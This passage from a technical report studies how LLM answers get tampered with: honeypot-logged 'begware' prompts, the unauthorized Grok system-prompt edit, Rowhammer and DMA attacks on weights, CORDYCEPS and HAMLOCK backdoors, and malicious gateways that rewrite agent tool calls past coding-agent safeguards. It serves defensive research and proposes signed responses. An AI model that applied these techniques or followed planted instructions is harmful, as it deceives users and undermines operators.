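The October malware also tried to copy credentials and model settings from gateway databases, although researchers could not tell whether it succeeded. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, the attacker was testing whether stolen Amazon keys gave access to AI models. This is a step towards LLMjacking, the use of someone else's paid account to run models. Microsoft (2026) saw similar activity in a separate investigation of attacks on LiteLLM servers, where intruders stole secrets, copied databases and installed miners. In all these cases, intruders read or tried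 to read the settings that determine answers, but nobody reported that they had changed them.

### What decoys and internet scans show

Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark recorded attempts to change answers. They built a honeypot that imitates Ollama without a model behind it, and ran four copies for 84 days from 29 June 2026, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other tracked a visitor's earlier actions and could answer simple prompts such as sums. Together, the four copies logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

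| Activity | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Asking about the software version or available models | about 230,800 |
| Sending prompts or other input to a model | 56,063 |
| Downloading a model | 3,832 |
| Creating a model | 121 |
| Uploading or deleting a model | 30 |

Most prompts were trivial, such as a multiplication, and probably tested whether a working model was there. In 29 of the attempts to create models, the sender gave the new model the name of an existing official one, either to deceive users or to test whether the server would allow it. Another 27 requests contained what Elzer and colleagues call "begware", instructions that make the model ask its users for money. The text requested a donation in bitcoin and announced that hackers had found a flaw in the system. Five more requests set up a persona called Drakonchik to recruit students and researchers for a supposed AI institute.

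On a real server with users, these instructions could have met all three conditions of a persistent compromise, because Ollama would have stored them with the model and applied them to every later conversation. Begware made up about one in 10,800 interactions, but more than a fifth of the attempts to create a model. Those attempts came from 16 addresses, so a few people may have made them all.

Other visitors wanted free computing. Between March and May 2026, Zenity (2026) caught three operators using its Ollama and LiteLLM decoys to power hacking tools, two of which were autonomous agents. Elzer and colleagues also logged 172 system prompts that told the decoy to pose as a more capable model. The prompts affected only the sender's own requests. The senders may have wanted to resell access to a cheap model as access to an expensive one, though Elzer and colleagues do not suggest this.

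A decoy can record what an attacker tries, but not what would have happened next on a real system. For example, no one was there to read the begware message. A decoy also attracts people who scan the whole internet for easy targets, while an intruder interested in a particular company has no reason to visit it. The number of addresses is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since one person can use many addresses.

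According to Reuters, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys surveyed publicly accessible Ollama servers for 293 days. About 30% of the servers were in China and 20% in the United States. The researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity, equivalent to about 2% of all the models observed. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had deliberately removed a model's safeguards.

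Estimates of the number of exposed servers vary with the method. Elzer and colleagues cite the search engine Shodan's count of nearly 20,000 Ollama servers and a study that found 152,137 over 362 days. The second figure is a running total, so it includes servers that were online only briefly. For LiteLLM, *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments and the C2 Servers* puts the number at 33,000.

None of these is a count of compromised servers. Some exposed machines may have no users, and some are honeypots. Even when researchers can read a server's system prompt, they cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it, because they do not know what the owner intended. Owners, intruders or both may have written the harmful prompts in the SentinelOne and Censys survey.

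### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the topic, but NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa that month.

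If xAI's account is right, the case meets all three conditions: someone without authorisation controlled the system prompt, the change persisted after the edit, and it altered replies to many people. xAI's description of the incident gives a start time but no end time, so it is less clear how long the change lasted. Whoever made the change could already edit the prompt, so they did not need malware. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the edit bypassed the company's review process and that xAI did not disclose who was responsible.

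An insider seems likely to have made the unauthorised change, since one of xAI's remedies was to stop employees from changing prompts without review. A similar incident had occurred in February 2025, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that an xAI co-founder blamed the earlier incident on an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change.

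The evidence that the May edit was unauthorised comes from xAI, which had an interest in saying so. The classification depends on whether such an edit was authorised. In July 2025, after Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", xAI removed another directive. If the company had added that directive on purpose, the episode was a bad decision by the operator rather than a compromise.

An outsider could make the same kind of edit with stolen accounts. Both Grok's prompt changes and LiteLLM's releases were supposed to go through review, but LiteLLM's attacker reportedly used one engineer's account to propose a change and another's to approve it. There is no public case of an outside intruder using stolen access to change what a major chatbot tells its users.

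### Do intruders leave the answers alone?

The simplest explanation for the lack of reported tampering is that intruders have more profitable uses for a server. Cryptocurrency mining and stolen keys pay quickly, and the attacker does not need to know who uses the server or what they ask. Altering answers pays only if the attacker can profit from what a particular reader then believes or does. It could also expose the miner, because a user who notices strange answers may prompt the owner to investigate.

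The other explanation is that tampering happens but is rarely noticed. Miners slow a machine down, and stolen keys lead to unexpected bills. LiteLLM's March malware was discovered because it malfunctioned. FutureSearch (2026) reports that its engineer was at first investigating a frozen laptop, and The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) adds that the package had crashed inside a code editor. Grok's altered replies were public and easy to spot. By contrast, tampering that made a model omit one unfavourable figure from a summary would not cause a crash or prompt a complaint.

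A LiteLLM bug from July 2026 shows how easily a changed prompt can escape notice. For six days, two versions of the gateway moved system messages to a different place in some requests before forwarding them. According to LiteLLM, the answers remained correct. The only symptoms were that stored prompts were reused less often and customers' daily costs doubled or tripled, so a change that did not affect costs would have been even harder to spot.

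Investigators may also not look for altered answers, so when an incident report doesn't mention them, it is often because nobody checked. After the March attack, LiteLLM told affected users to replace their secrets, search for malicious files and check which versions they had installed. It did not tell them to compare system prompts or model settings with a trusted copy.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all campaigns against LLM servers altered some answers. If investigators always noticed, four independent campaigns would all come up clean with a probability of only

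0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

If they noticed one time in ten, each campaign would have a 5% chance of producing a report, and the probability of four without one would be

(1 − 0.5 × 0.1)⁴ ≈ 0.81

The four real campaigns described here (PoeLLM, the two LiteLLM attacks and the OpenWebUI infections) therefore provide little evidence of how common tampering is unless investigators were likely to notice it.

Analysts took apart several of the criminals' automated tools and listed functions for mining, stealing, spreading and fetching more code, but none for rewriting answers. This supports the view that these criminals mostly want money, and the evidence does not depend on whether any victim was checking the answers. It does not cover what a person might do by hand through a remote shell, or what later downloads might contain. The begware requests also show that at least a few attackers try to change what models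 tell people, although a demand for bitcoin is an especially easy form of tampering to notice.

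## Tampering with model weights in files, memory and hardware

An attacker can also change the model's weights, *θ*. These changes are harder to notice than a planted sentence or an edited system prompt, which an administrator can read, because weights are billions of numbers with no readable meaning. In their own tests, researchers have altered weights, or the calculation that uses them, in stored files, in working memory and with the help of the hardware. None of this evidence comes from an attack on a live service.

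### From a changed weight to a changed answer

To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score. It multiplies numbers that represent the prompt by weights, adds up the products, and repeats this over many layers. Each token's probability is then proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. Suppose a user asks whether some event will happen, and only two tokens are possible: "likely", with a score of 1, and "unlikely", with a score of 3. The probability of "likely" is

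e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12

If altered weights add 4 to the score of "likely", this rises to

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.88

and the model usually gives the opposite answer, just as fluently.

How useful this is to an attacker depends on how it affects the model's other answers. A targeted change adds the extra 4 only when the prompt concerns this event and leaves the model's behaviour otherwise unchanged. This usually takes many coordinated adjustments, which attackers find by training the model on examples of the behaviour they want. Crude damage shifts the scores for all prompts and lowers accuracy overall. It is far easier to cause, since almost any large enough error will do, but users soon notice that the assistant answers everything badly. In practice, crude damage is closer to a loss of availability than to a falsified answer.

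### Why one bit can matter so much

Computers store each weight as a row of bits. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, *s*, five for the exponent, *E*, and ten for the fraction, *f*. The stored number is normally

(−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, which is 14 in binary, and the fraction is zero. Changing one bit has very different effects depending on its position:

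| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes this weight by about a tenth of one per cent. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to *E*, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Most weights in a trained model are smaller than 1, so their highest exponent bit is 0 and a flip makes them enormous. One such weight dominates every sum it enters, and later layers carry the error into the scores of all tokens, crudely damaging the model's output.

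### GPUHammer

Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of memory cells can make charge leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data it has no permission to access. Researchers had exploited it in ordinary computer memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced it on a separate graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, in *GPUHammer*.

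The attack targeted the Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. Hammering four of its memory banks flipped eight bits. In the test, the attacker was an ordinary user who shared the GPU with the victim and arranged for the victim's model to load on top of a weak memory cell. When the flip hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 fell from about 80% to 0.1% or less, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Four other classifiers fell just as far. Two other flips hit fraction bits and, as expected, changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

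The published accuracy figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each flipping a bit in a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average. The attack failed on models that store weights in 32 bits, where none of the available flips hit the critical exponent bit. Lin and colleagues did not test a language model. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, the people most at risk are those who manage cloud systems in which several customers share a GPU, not home or office users.

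### Which attacks need memory protection switched off

One protection is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. GPUHammer works only with ECC off, and Nvidia advised users to turn it on. Some leave it off because, on these cards, it takes up about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. Another protection is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of a computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

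Three papers from 2026 went beyond damaging single weights. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. A program without special rights could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. Lin and colleagues next disabled a single instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for the matrix arithmetic on which neural networks depend. The accuracy of five image classifiers dropped to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the attack, because they were intact. In terms of the formula for an LLM's answer, this attack changes *F* but not *θ*.

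GPUBreach also copied an LLM's weights out of a running server but did not try to alter them. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory no longer depends on the location of weak memory cells, and could in principle replace a whole set of weights with values prepared in advance. Rowhammer could then be used to make targeted changes to a model rather than only crude damage, though none of these papers demonstrates this.

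GDDRHammer and GeForge, two other attacks from 2026, also corrupt page tables. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that GeForge, tested on an RTX 3060 card, gained full administrator control of the host, the computer that contains the GPU. Both attacks ran with the IOMMU switched off, whereas GPUBreach took over the host with it on by exploiting errors in Nvidia's driver software. All three required ECC to be off.

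Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated ECC as well in *GPUThor*. With ECC off, their method produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer, enough for two or three to fall in the same 16-byte block. On an A6000 with ECC on, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair and one that it missed. In the missed case, ECC misidentified three flipped bits as a single-bit error and "repaired" the wrong bit, so the program continued with corrupted data.

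An attacker could use even the detected errors, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it shuts down, and a prepared attack needs less than one millisecond to take control of the host if the IOMMU is off. The attack using the undetected error worked even with both protections on, after about four days of preparation.

| Attack | Works with ECC on? | Works with the IOMMU on? | Result |
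|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | No | Yes, since it stays within GPU memory | Image classifiers reduced to guessing |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | No | Shown only with it off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | No | Yes | Altered GPU code; control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | Yes | Yes, using an undetected error | GPU crashes; control of the host |

Nvidia updated its guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, passed the guidance on to its members and reported that GPUThor has no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software and hardware vulnerabilities.

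All of these attacks succeeded on GDDR6, a type of memory common in workstation cards. Lin and colleagues also tested GPUThor on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the related GDDR6X and newer GDDR6, but it flipped no bits on them. Large commercial chatbots mostly run on data-centre chips with HBM, so the danger so far is mainly to organisations that run their own models on workstation cards or rent such cards in the cloud.

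### A flipped bit in a language model

The image classifiers leave open what a single flip does to an LLM. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, studied models stored as .gguf files, a format that packs a compressed model into one file. They rank each bit *i* by how much flipping it shifts the model's predictions:

S(i) = E_x [ D( P_i(y | x) ‖ P(y | x) ) ]

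*P* is the original model's probability distribution for the next token *y* after the input *x*, *P_i* is the distribution after the flip, *D* measures the difference between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and *E_x* averages over inputs. A high score means the flip greatly changes the answers users are likely to get.

One reported bit flip cut a model's accuracy from 73.5% to zero. Others led to factual errors, poor reasoning or harmful replies, including the statement that humans should be exterminated. Compressed weights often have no exponent of their own, but blocks of them share a scale factor that has one. This may explain how one bit can do so much harm. Yan and colleagues carried out the complete attack on a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights, using a low-privilege login on the victim's machine. It altered the model's copy in main memory and left the file on disk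 unchanged.

These figures warrant caution. The description of the experiment mentions "500-bit flip units", so it is unclear which results come from flipping a single bit. Yan and colleagues also give a puzzling attack rate of about 464 "times per second", whereas GPUHammer needed at least 12,300 activations of one row within 23 milliseconds, or more than 500,000 a second. The required rate does not usually differ by a factor of a thousand between memory types, so each of the 464 presumably stands for many accesses.

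The harmful replies look more like the result of crude damage than of targeted change. Flips chosen to produce them left the models with an average accuracy of 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. Answers from a model in that state might alarm users, who would probably not trust them. Larger models seem to be more resistant. After 5,000 flips, accuracy was about 5% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 58% for one with 70 billion.

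### Eclypsium's demonstration

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated something closer to the attack that matters most for output integrity, in which a model gives a believable false answer to a particular question. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Eclypsium's researchers remotely tampered with a model's weights on an Nvidia platform and greatly increased the probability that the model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. It is unclear from the report whether altered weights or altered code caused that answer.

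The attack relies on direct memory access, a normal feature that lets devices read and write a server's memory without going through its main processor. An attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches one of two small computers inside the server: the data processing unit (DPU), which handles functions such as network traffic, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators control the machine remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. An attacker with access to the DPU can then change code and data in memory. According to Eclypsium, the whole attack takes less than a minute.

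A spokesperson for Nvidia called the scenarios hypothetical, said the company had found nothing "the industry wasn't previously aware of", and added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that such protections help only if operators configure and use them properly. These positions are compatible. The companies disagree about how many servers run without the protections, but neither gave a number. CNN did not list the settings involved, but the IOMMU is the standard defence against this kind of attack, and Lin and colleagues note in *GPUThor* that Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, commonly leaves it off by default. In the summer of 2026 the researcher HD Moore disclosed several flaws in BMCs that could give an attacker the access this attack needs.

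Two outside hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. This makes the intrusion easy to believe, but its effect on the model is harder to judge. The report does not name the model or give probabilities before and after the attack, a success rate, or any test of whether other answers stayed normal. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the change was as targeted as the examples suggest or whether the assistant had become reckless about every medical question, since either could lead it to tell someone with chest pain to stay at home.

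### Backdoors in the weights file

An attacker who can replace the model file a server loads has a much easier task than one who flips bits in memory. The attacker can take time to train an altered version, test that ordinary answers still look right, and then swap the files. Comparing file hashes would detect the swap, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when it was downloaded.

Defenders have tools that look for the fixed trigger phrase of a backdoor planted through poisoned training data. *CORDYCEPS* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026) describes an attack with no single trigger to search for. Its poisoned examples teach the model to find instructions hidden in harmless-looking statements about everyday knowledge, so the attacker can send a new instruction each time.

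Shao and colleagues tested five LLMs, usually with poisoned examples making up 10% of the fine-tuning data. At 1%, the attack was still about 90% as effective. It succeeded in up to 93% of cases after defences designed to remove backdoors, and in up to 98% after defences against prompt injection, though these are the highest rates rather than averages. Because 10% is a large share of a dataset for an outsider to control, the 1% result is more relevant to operators who collect training text from public sources.

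A backdoor like this also makes planted text more dangerous, because the model has learned to follow instructions that look like facts about nature or history. The attacker could place such a sentence in a document store and rely on the model to act on it. The model and the sentence would each look harmless if inspected separately.

### HAMLOCK: a backdoor split between model and chip

Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack from the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida that splits a backdoor between a model and the chip it runs on. The attacker adjusts the weights of at most three neurons, the computing units of a network, so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains a trigger such as a coloured square. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly. A hidden circuit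 in the chip monitors those neurons. When their values jump, it signals another circuit, which adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen category.

The simplest version of the attack made models running on the malicious chip misclassify every image that contained the trigger, across four datasets and all the models tested. A version that used several neurons succeeded about 95% of the time. Without the chip, fewer than 1% of the trigger images were misclassified, and two well-known scanners for tampered models detected nothing. Those scanners look for inputs that make a model give wrong answers, but the trigger rarely causes such errors until the model runs on the attacker's hardware. Fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of a network) did not weaken the attack.

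The tests used image classifiers, and only part of the result carries over to language models. The last step would work in much the same way, because an LLM also ends its calculation with a list of scores, and adding a large number to one score forces a particular token, as in the example of "likely" and "unlikely". But a classifier gives its whole answer in one step, while a summary consists of hundreds of tokens. Forcing a single token could reverse a yes-or-no verdict or change a digit. To rewrite an argument convincingly, the circuit would have to intervene repeatedly and adapt to the surrounding text, which is much harder for small, fixed hardware.

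LLMs are also harder to attack this way because they are spread across many chips, and the circuit has to be on whichever chip processes the chosen neurons. Operators also replace models far more often than chips, and a new model would not contain the matching neurons unless the attacker tampered with it too. HAMLOCK fits best where one model stays on one specialised chip for years, as in a car or a camera. However, it exposes a weakness in testing that applies to every kind of model, which is that a clean result from the weights file is weak evidence of how the model behaves on hardware the tester has not examined.

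### How long each change lasts

On the scale of events that a compromise can survive, these attacks are far apart.

| Where the change is | What it survives | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory or main memory | Later requests and new sessions, while the model stays loaded | Loading clean weights |
| Weights file | Restarts, and also rebuilds and new machines if the operator keeps the file in separate storage | Replacing the file with a clean one |
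| Firmware of a DPU or BMC | Restarts and rebuilds from a clean image | Reinstalling the firmware or replacing the device |
| Circuits in a chip | Everything short of new hardware | Replacing the chip, or switching to a model without the matching neurons |

The Rowhammer attacks on weights and GPU code, the single-bit study and the tampering that Eclypsium demonstrated all change data in memory. A busy service may keep a model loaded for weeks, and every user in that time gets answers from the altered copy. Restarting only the serving program may not help against an attack on main memory, because the new process may reuse the copy of the file that the operating system already holds there. Restarting the whole machine forces it to read the file again, but the weak memory cells remain, so an attacker who still has access can repeat the attack.

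Firmware is different because it can contain a program that makes the change again. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a talk by Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael, presents what they describe as the first known bootkit for a DPU. A bootkit is malicious code that runs before a device's operating system starts. On Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, they bypassed Secure Boot, which is supposed to allow only approved software to start, and then attacked the host's memory from the DPU. Because a DPU is a separate computer with its own software, wiping and reinstalling the host does not remove the bootkit.

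BMCs offer a similar hiding place. In January 2026 the security company Binarly announced two flaws in BMCs from the server maker Supermicro that let attackers install malicious firmware. It warned that such firmware can survive the standard procedure for preparing a server for its next user. Binarly sells firmware security, but NVIDIA reached a similar conclusion after its researchers found that a BMC they studied could write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings. They used this access to turn off the host's Secure Boot.

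Together, these findings suggest how altered answers could return after a clean-up. The operator would rebuild the server and load verified weights, but the DPU would start with the attacker's code still in place, and that code would change the weights in memory again. Researchers have demonstrated the bootkit, the access to the host's memory and the altered answers, but no published test has shown the false answers returning after a server is rebuilt. The malicious code would also have to find the right weights in memory after every restart. If the operator had installed a new version of the model, the attacker would have to prepare new changes, because the old ones would no longer fit.

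## Gateways that rewrite requests and responses

An attacker who controls a gateway can change a model's answers even when every machine at the provider works normally, because both requests and responses pass through the gateway.

### Why encryption does not keep a gateway out

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protection for internet traffic, encrypts the connection between two machines. With a gateway, the user's software has one such connection to the gateway, and the gateway has another to the provider. The gateway has to decrypt each request to see which model the user wants, and it encrypts the text again before sending it on. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an eavesdropper would have to break the encryption, whereas the gateway reads the text with the user's permission. Nothing in this arrangement prevents the gateway from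 also editing the text, although the permission was meant only for reading.

Gateways also forward requests to other gateways. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, which sends traffic through the service OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. Each intermediary can read and change all the requests and responses, but the developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the others.

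A gateway can replace the request *u* with *u′* before the model runs, or the answer *y* with *y′* afterwards. If an application has already assembled the prompt, the gateway can also edit the system prompt, memory and documents inside it. Suppose an employee attaches a report and asks whether the company met its profit target, which it missed by 3%.

| Gateway | What reaches the model | Model's answer | What the employee reads |
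|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | The question and the report | No, it fell 3% short. | No, it fell 3% short. |
| Alters the request | The question and a report with a lower target | Yes, it met the target. | Yes, it met the target. |
| Alters the response | The question and the report | No, it fell 3% short. | Yes, it met the target. |

The model processes its input correctly in all three cases. The provider's records could reveal the tampering, but a customer who buys through a reseller usually cannot access them because the account belongs to the reseller.

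A change made at the gateway survives anything the provider does to its own systems, including loading clean weights and replacing hardware. It lasts until the user stops sending traffic through the gateway or someone removes the tampering. The attacker may be the gateway's rightful owner. In that case, the answers are judged against the service the user ordered, because a dishonest owner intends the alterations.

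### Malicious gateways on the open market

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 gateways for altered tool calls, the structured instructions a model generates for an agent to run a command or edit a file. They bought access to 28 gateways on Taobao, on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

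The researchers opened an account with each gateway and ran a coding agent through it on an isolated machine. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. An analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases. A gateway counted as malicious only if it replaced a command or software package with one an attacker controlled.

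One of the 28 paid gateways and eight free ones did so. Two of the nine hid it. One began only after 50 requests, and the other acted only on projects in the programming languages Rust or Go whose agent ran commands without asking for approval. Other gateways may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum. Because only one paid gateway was caught, the true share of malicious paid gateways could plausibly lie between 0.1% and 18%, even if the 28 had been a random sample.

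Theft of secrets, a breach of confidentiality, was more common than alteration of commands. Seventeen free gateways led to the use of Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. The study provides little evidence about altered prose, because a gateway that only reworded a summary would not have met its definition of malicious.

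The operator of a legitimate gateway can unknowingly route traffic through a malicious one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured gateways as decoys, and other operators' services began sending customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without user approval. The researchers could have altered any of these sessions. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one compromised gateway can change a tool call without the others in the chain detecting it.

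### Cheaper models and unexplained tokens

In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) tested 20 gateways that sell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 responses to ordinary requests for code and set-up instructions and found no confirmed cases of injected content.

The two results are compatible. If 9 in every 428 gateways were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none with a probability of

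(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

The studies also covered different markets and behaviour. Liu and colleagues mostly tested gateways from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, while Wu and colleagues tested only gateways that had an English interface and accepted cards or PayPal. They sent separate, harmless requests and executed nothing, so their tests would not have triggered a gateway that acts only during autonomous coding sessions.

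They did find that answers to a fixed set of questions differed in accuracy from the official service's at seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a gateway's version of Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official version.

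A cheaper model is an obvious explanation, but hidden instructions, different settings or stored answers could have the same effect. One gateway looked normal at first, but later it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. That would fit a service that sends some requests to an older model.

Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36, while three gateways reported about 4,400. These gateways had either inflated the count or added long hidden instructions, and only hidden instructions could change an answer. At the six gateways where Wu and colleagues could check the account balance, charges matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six had charged for surplus tokens, so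 a matching bill does not show that the count is right.

| Problem | Evidence | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious rewriting | 9 of 428 gateways in Liu and colleagues' study; none confirmed among 20 in Wu and colleagues' | The attacker chooses what the agent does or the user reads |
| Substitution of a cheaper model | Differences in accuracy at 9 of 20 gateways, with the cause unproven | Usually more errors, but nobody chooses which |
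| Billing faults | Large token surpluses at 5 of 20 gateways | None, unless the surplus comes from hidden instructions |

Secretly substituting another model is also a failure of output integrity, because the user does not get the chosen model's answer. But it is a way of cutting costs, and such cases are not evidence that gateways are steering what people believe.

### Experiments with altered questions

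In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing a request can corrupt a factual answer. They took 1,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge collections and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3-8B. For each model, they kept only the questions it could answer correctly, then altered them in three ways.

| Addition to the question | Average share of answers that became wrong |
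|---|---|
| An instruction to answer incorrectly | 55.3% |
| A relevant but false statement | 42.9% |
| A statement about something unrelated | 26.3% |

False statements worked much better on small models. GPT-4o still answered between 75% and 93% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection, while Phi-3.5-mini answered only about 30% correctly. The instruction was most effective on GPT-4o-mini, which gave wrong answers 85.3% of the time. The model was following the request it received and had no way to detect that the user had not written the instruction. All seven models are now old. Newer ones may be better at rejecting false statements, but following instructions well does not protect a model from an instruction that the gateway has added.

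The models tended to be less certain when they gave a wrong answer after an attack. Fastowski and colleagues trained classifiers to detect attacks from the probabilities that the models assigned to their tokens. When the attack was an added instruction, the classifiers ranked a randomly chosen attacked answer as more suspicious than an unattacked one about 95% of the time. Such classifiers would help a provider more than a user behind a bad gateway, because the gateway could also change the probabilities before they reach the user.

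### Experiments with altered responses

An attacker needs no special technique to change prose after the model has written it. Researchers have concentrated on coding agents, which can act on an altered response before anyone reads it.

Luo and colleagues built a gateway that changed one part of a tool call and then had the same model reword the surrounding text to match. They tested it with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

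| Test | Result with altered responses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing real bugs in Django, a web framework | 69.0% of patches failed a hidden security check | 10.5% without tampering |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | 99.7% of solutions that passed the visible tests contained the planted weakness | 0% without tampering |
| Agent Security Bench, with agents in ten professional roles | The agent carried out the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks | 42.6% with direct prompt injection |
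| AgentDojo, with tasks such as banking and travel booking | The attack succeeded in 72.5% of cases | The user's own task still succeeded in 50.3% |

The Django figure covers all the altered patches, including those that failed the ordinary tests. About 52% of the altered patches passed, compared with 58% of the unaltered ones, so the test results did little to reveal the tampering. In one example, the gateway changed a single function so that a web page would treat text from visitors as trusted code. The patch passed the tests, and Claude Code reported a verified fix.

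The gateway's success rate is not directly comparable with that of prompt injection. Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, whereas the gateway alters the response after the model has produced it. The gateway's higher success rate mainly shows that training a model to resist manipulation does not protect its responses from later changes.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether the agents' own safeguards would stop altered tool calls. They wrote 400 malicious calls and inserted each into three real repair tasks, giving 1,200 runs per set-up. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls. Even the more restrictive modes failed. Claude Code's planning mode relies on an instruction to the model not to change anything, but a gateway can add a forbidden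 call after the model has obeyed. Some other modes use a model to review each action, but the review request also goes through the gateway. Fu and colleagues did not test modes in which a person approves every command.

Extra checks on Claude Code stopped only some of the malicious calls. A list of permitted websites and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of them, and a reviewing model that the agent reached directly, without the gateway, stopped 39% to 64%. Success on the original tasks fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points in tests with four models behind Claude Code, so a developer could easily see a completed task and suspect nothing.

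A stricter filter in Liu and colleagues' study blocked every malicious command in an artificial test and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. However, it blocked none of the commands that an attacker had designed to evade it. All these checks test for tool calls that look dangerous, so they can't determine whether the model wrote a call.

### Responses signed by the provider

A digital signature can answer that question. The holder of a private key computes the signature from a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text has not changed. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its models' tool calls. Luo and colleagues built a working version called sign-c, which operates as follows:

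1. The user installs a small local program containing the provider's public key and a rule that its responses must carry a signature. The program has to come from a source that the gateway does not control.
2. The local program signs each request, and a signing server at the provider checks it.
3. After the model responds, the signing server extracts the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, and puts them into a standard form.
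4. The server signs a short record that ties them to the request.
5. The gateway forwards the response. It may change spacing or the order of fields, because the standard form ignores such differences.
6. The local program rebuilds the record from what has arrived. It passes the tool calls to the agent only if the records match and the signature is valid.

The record is

b = (i, n, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

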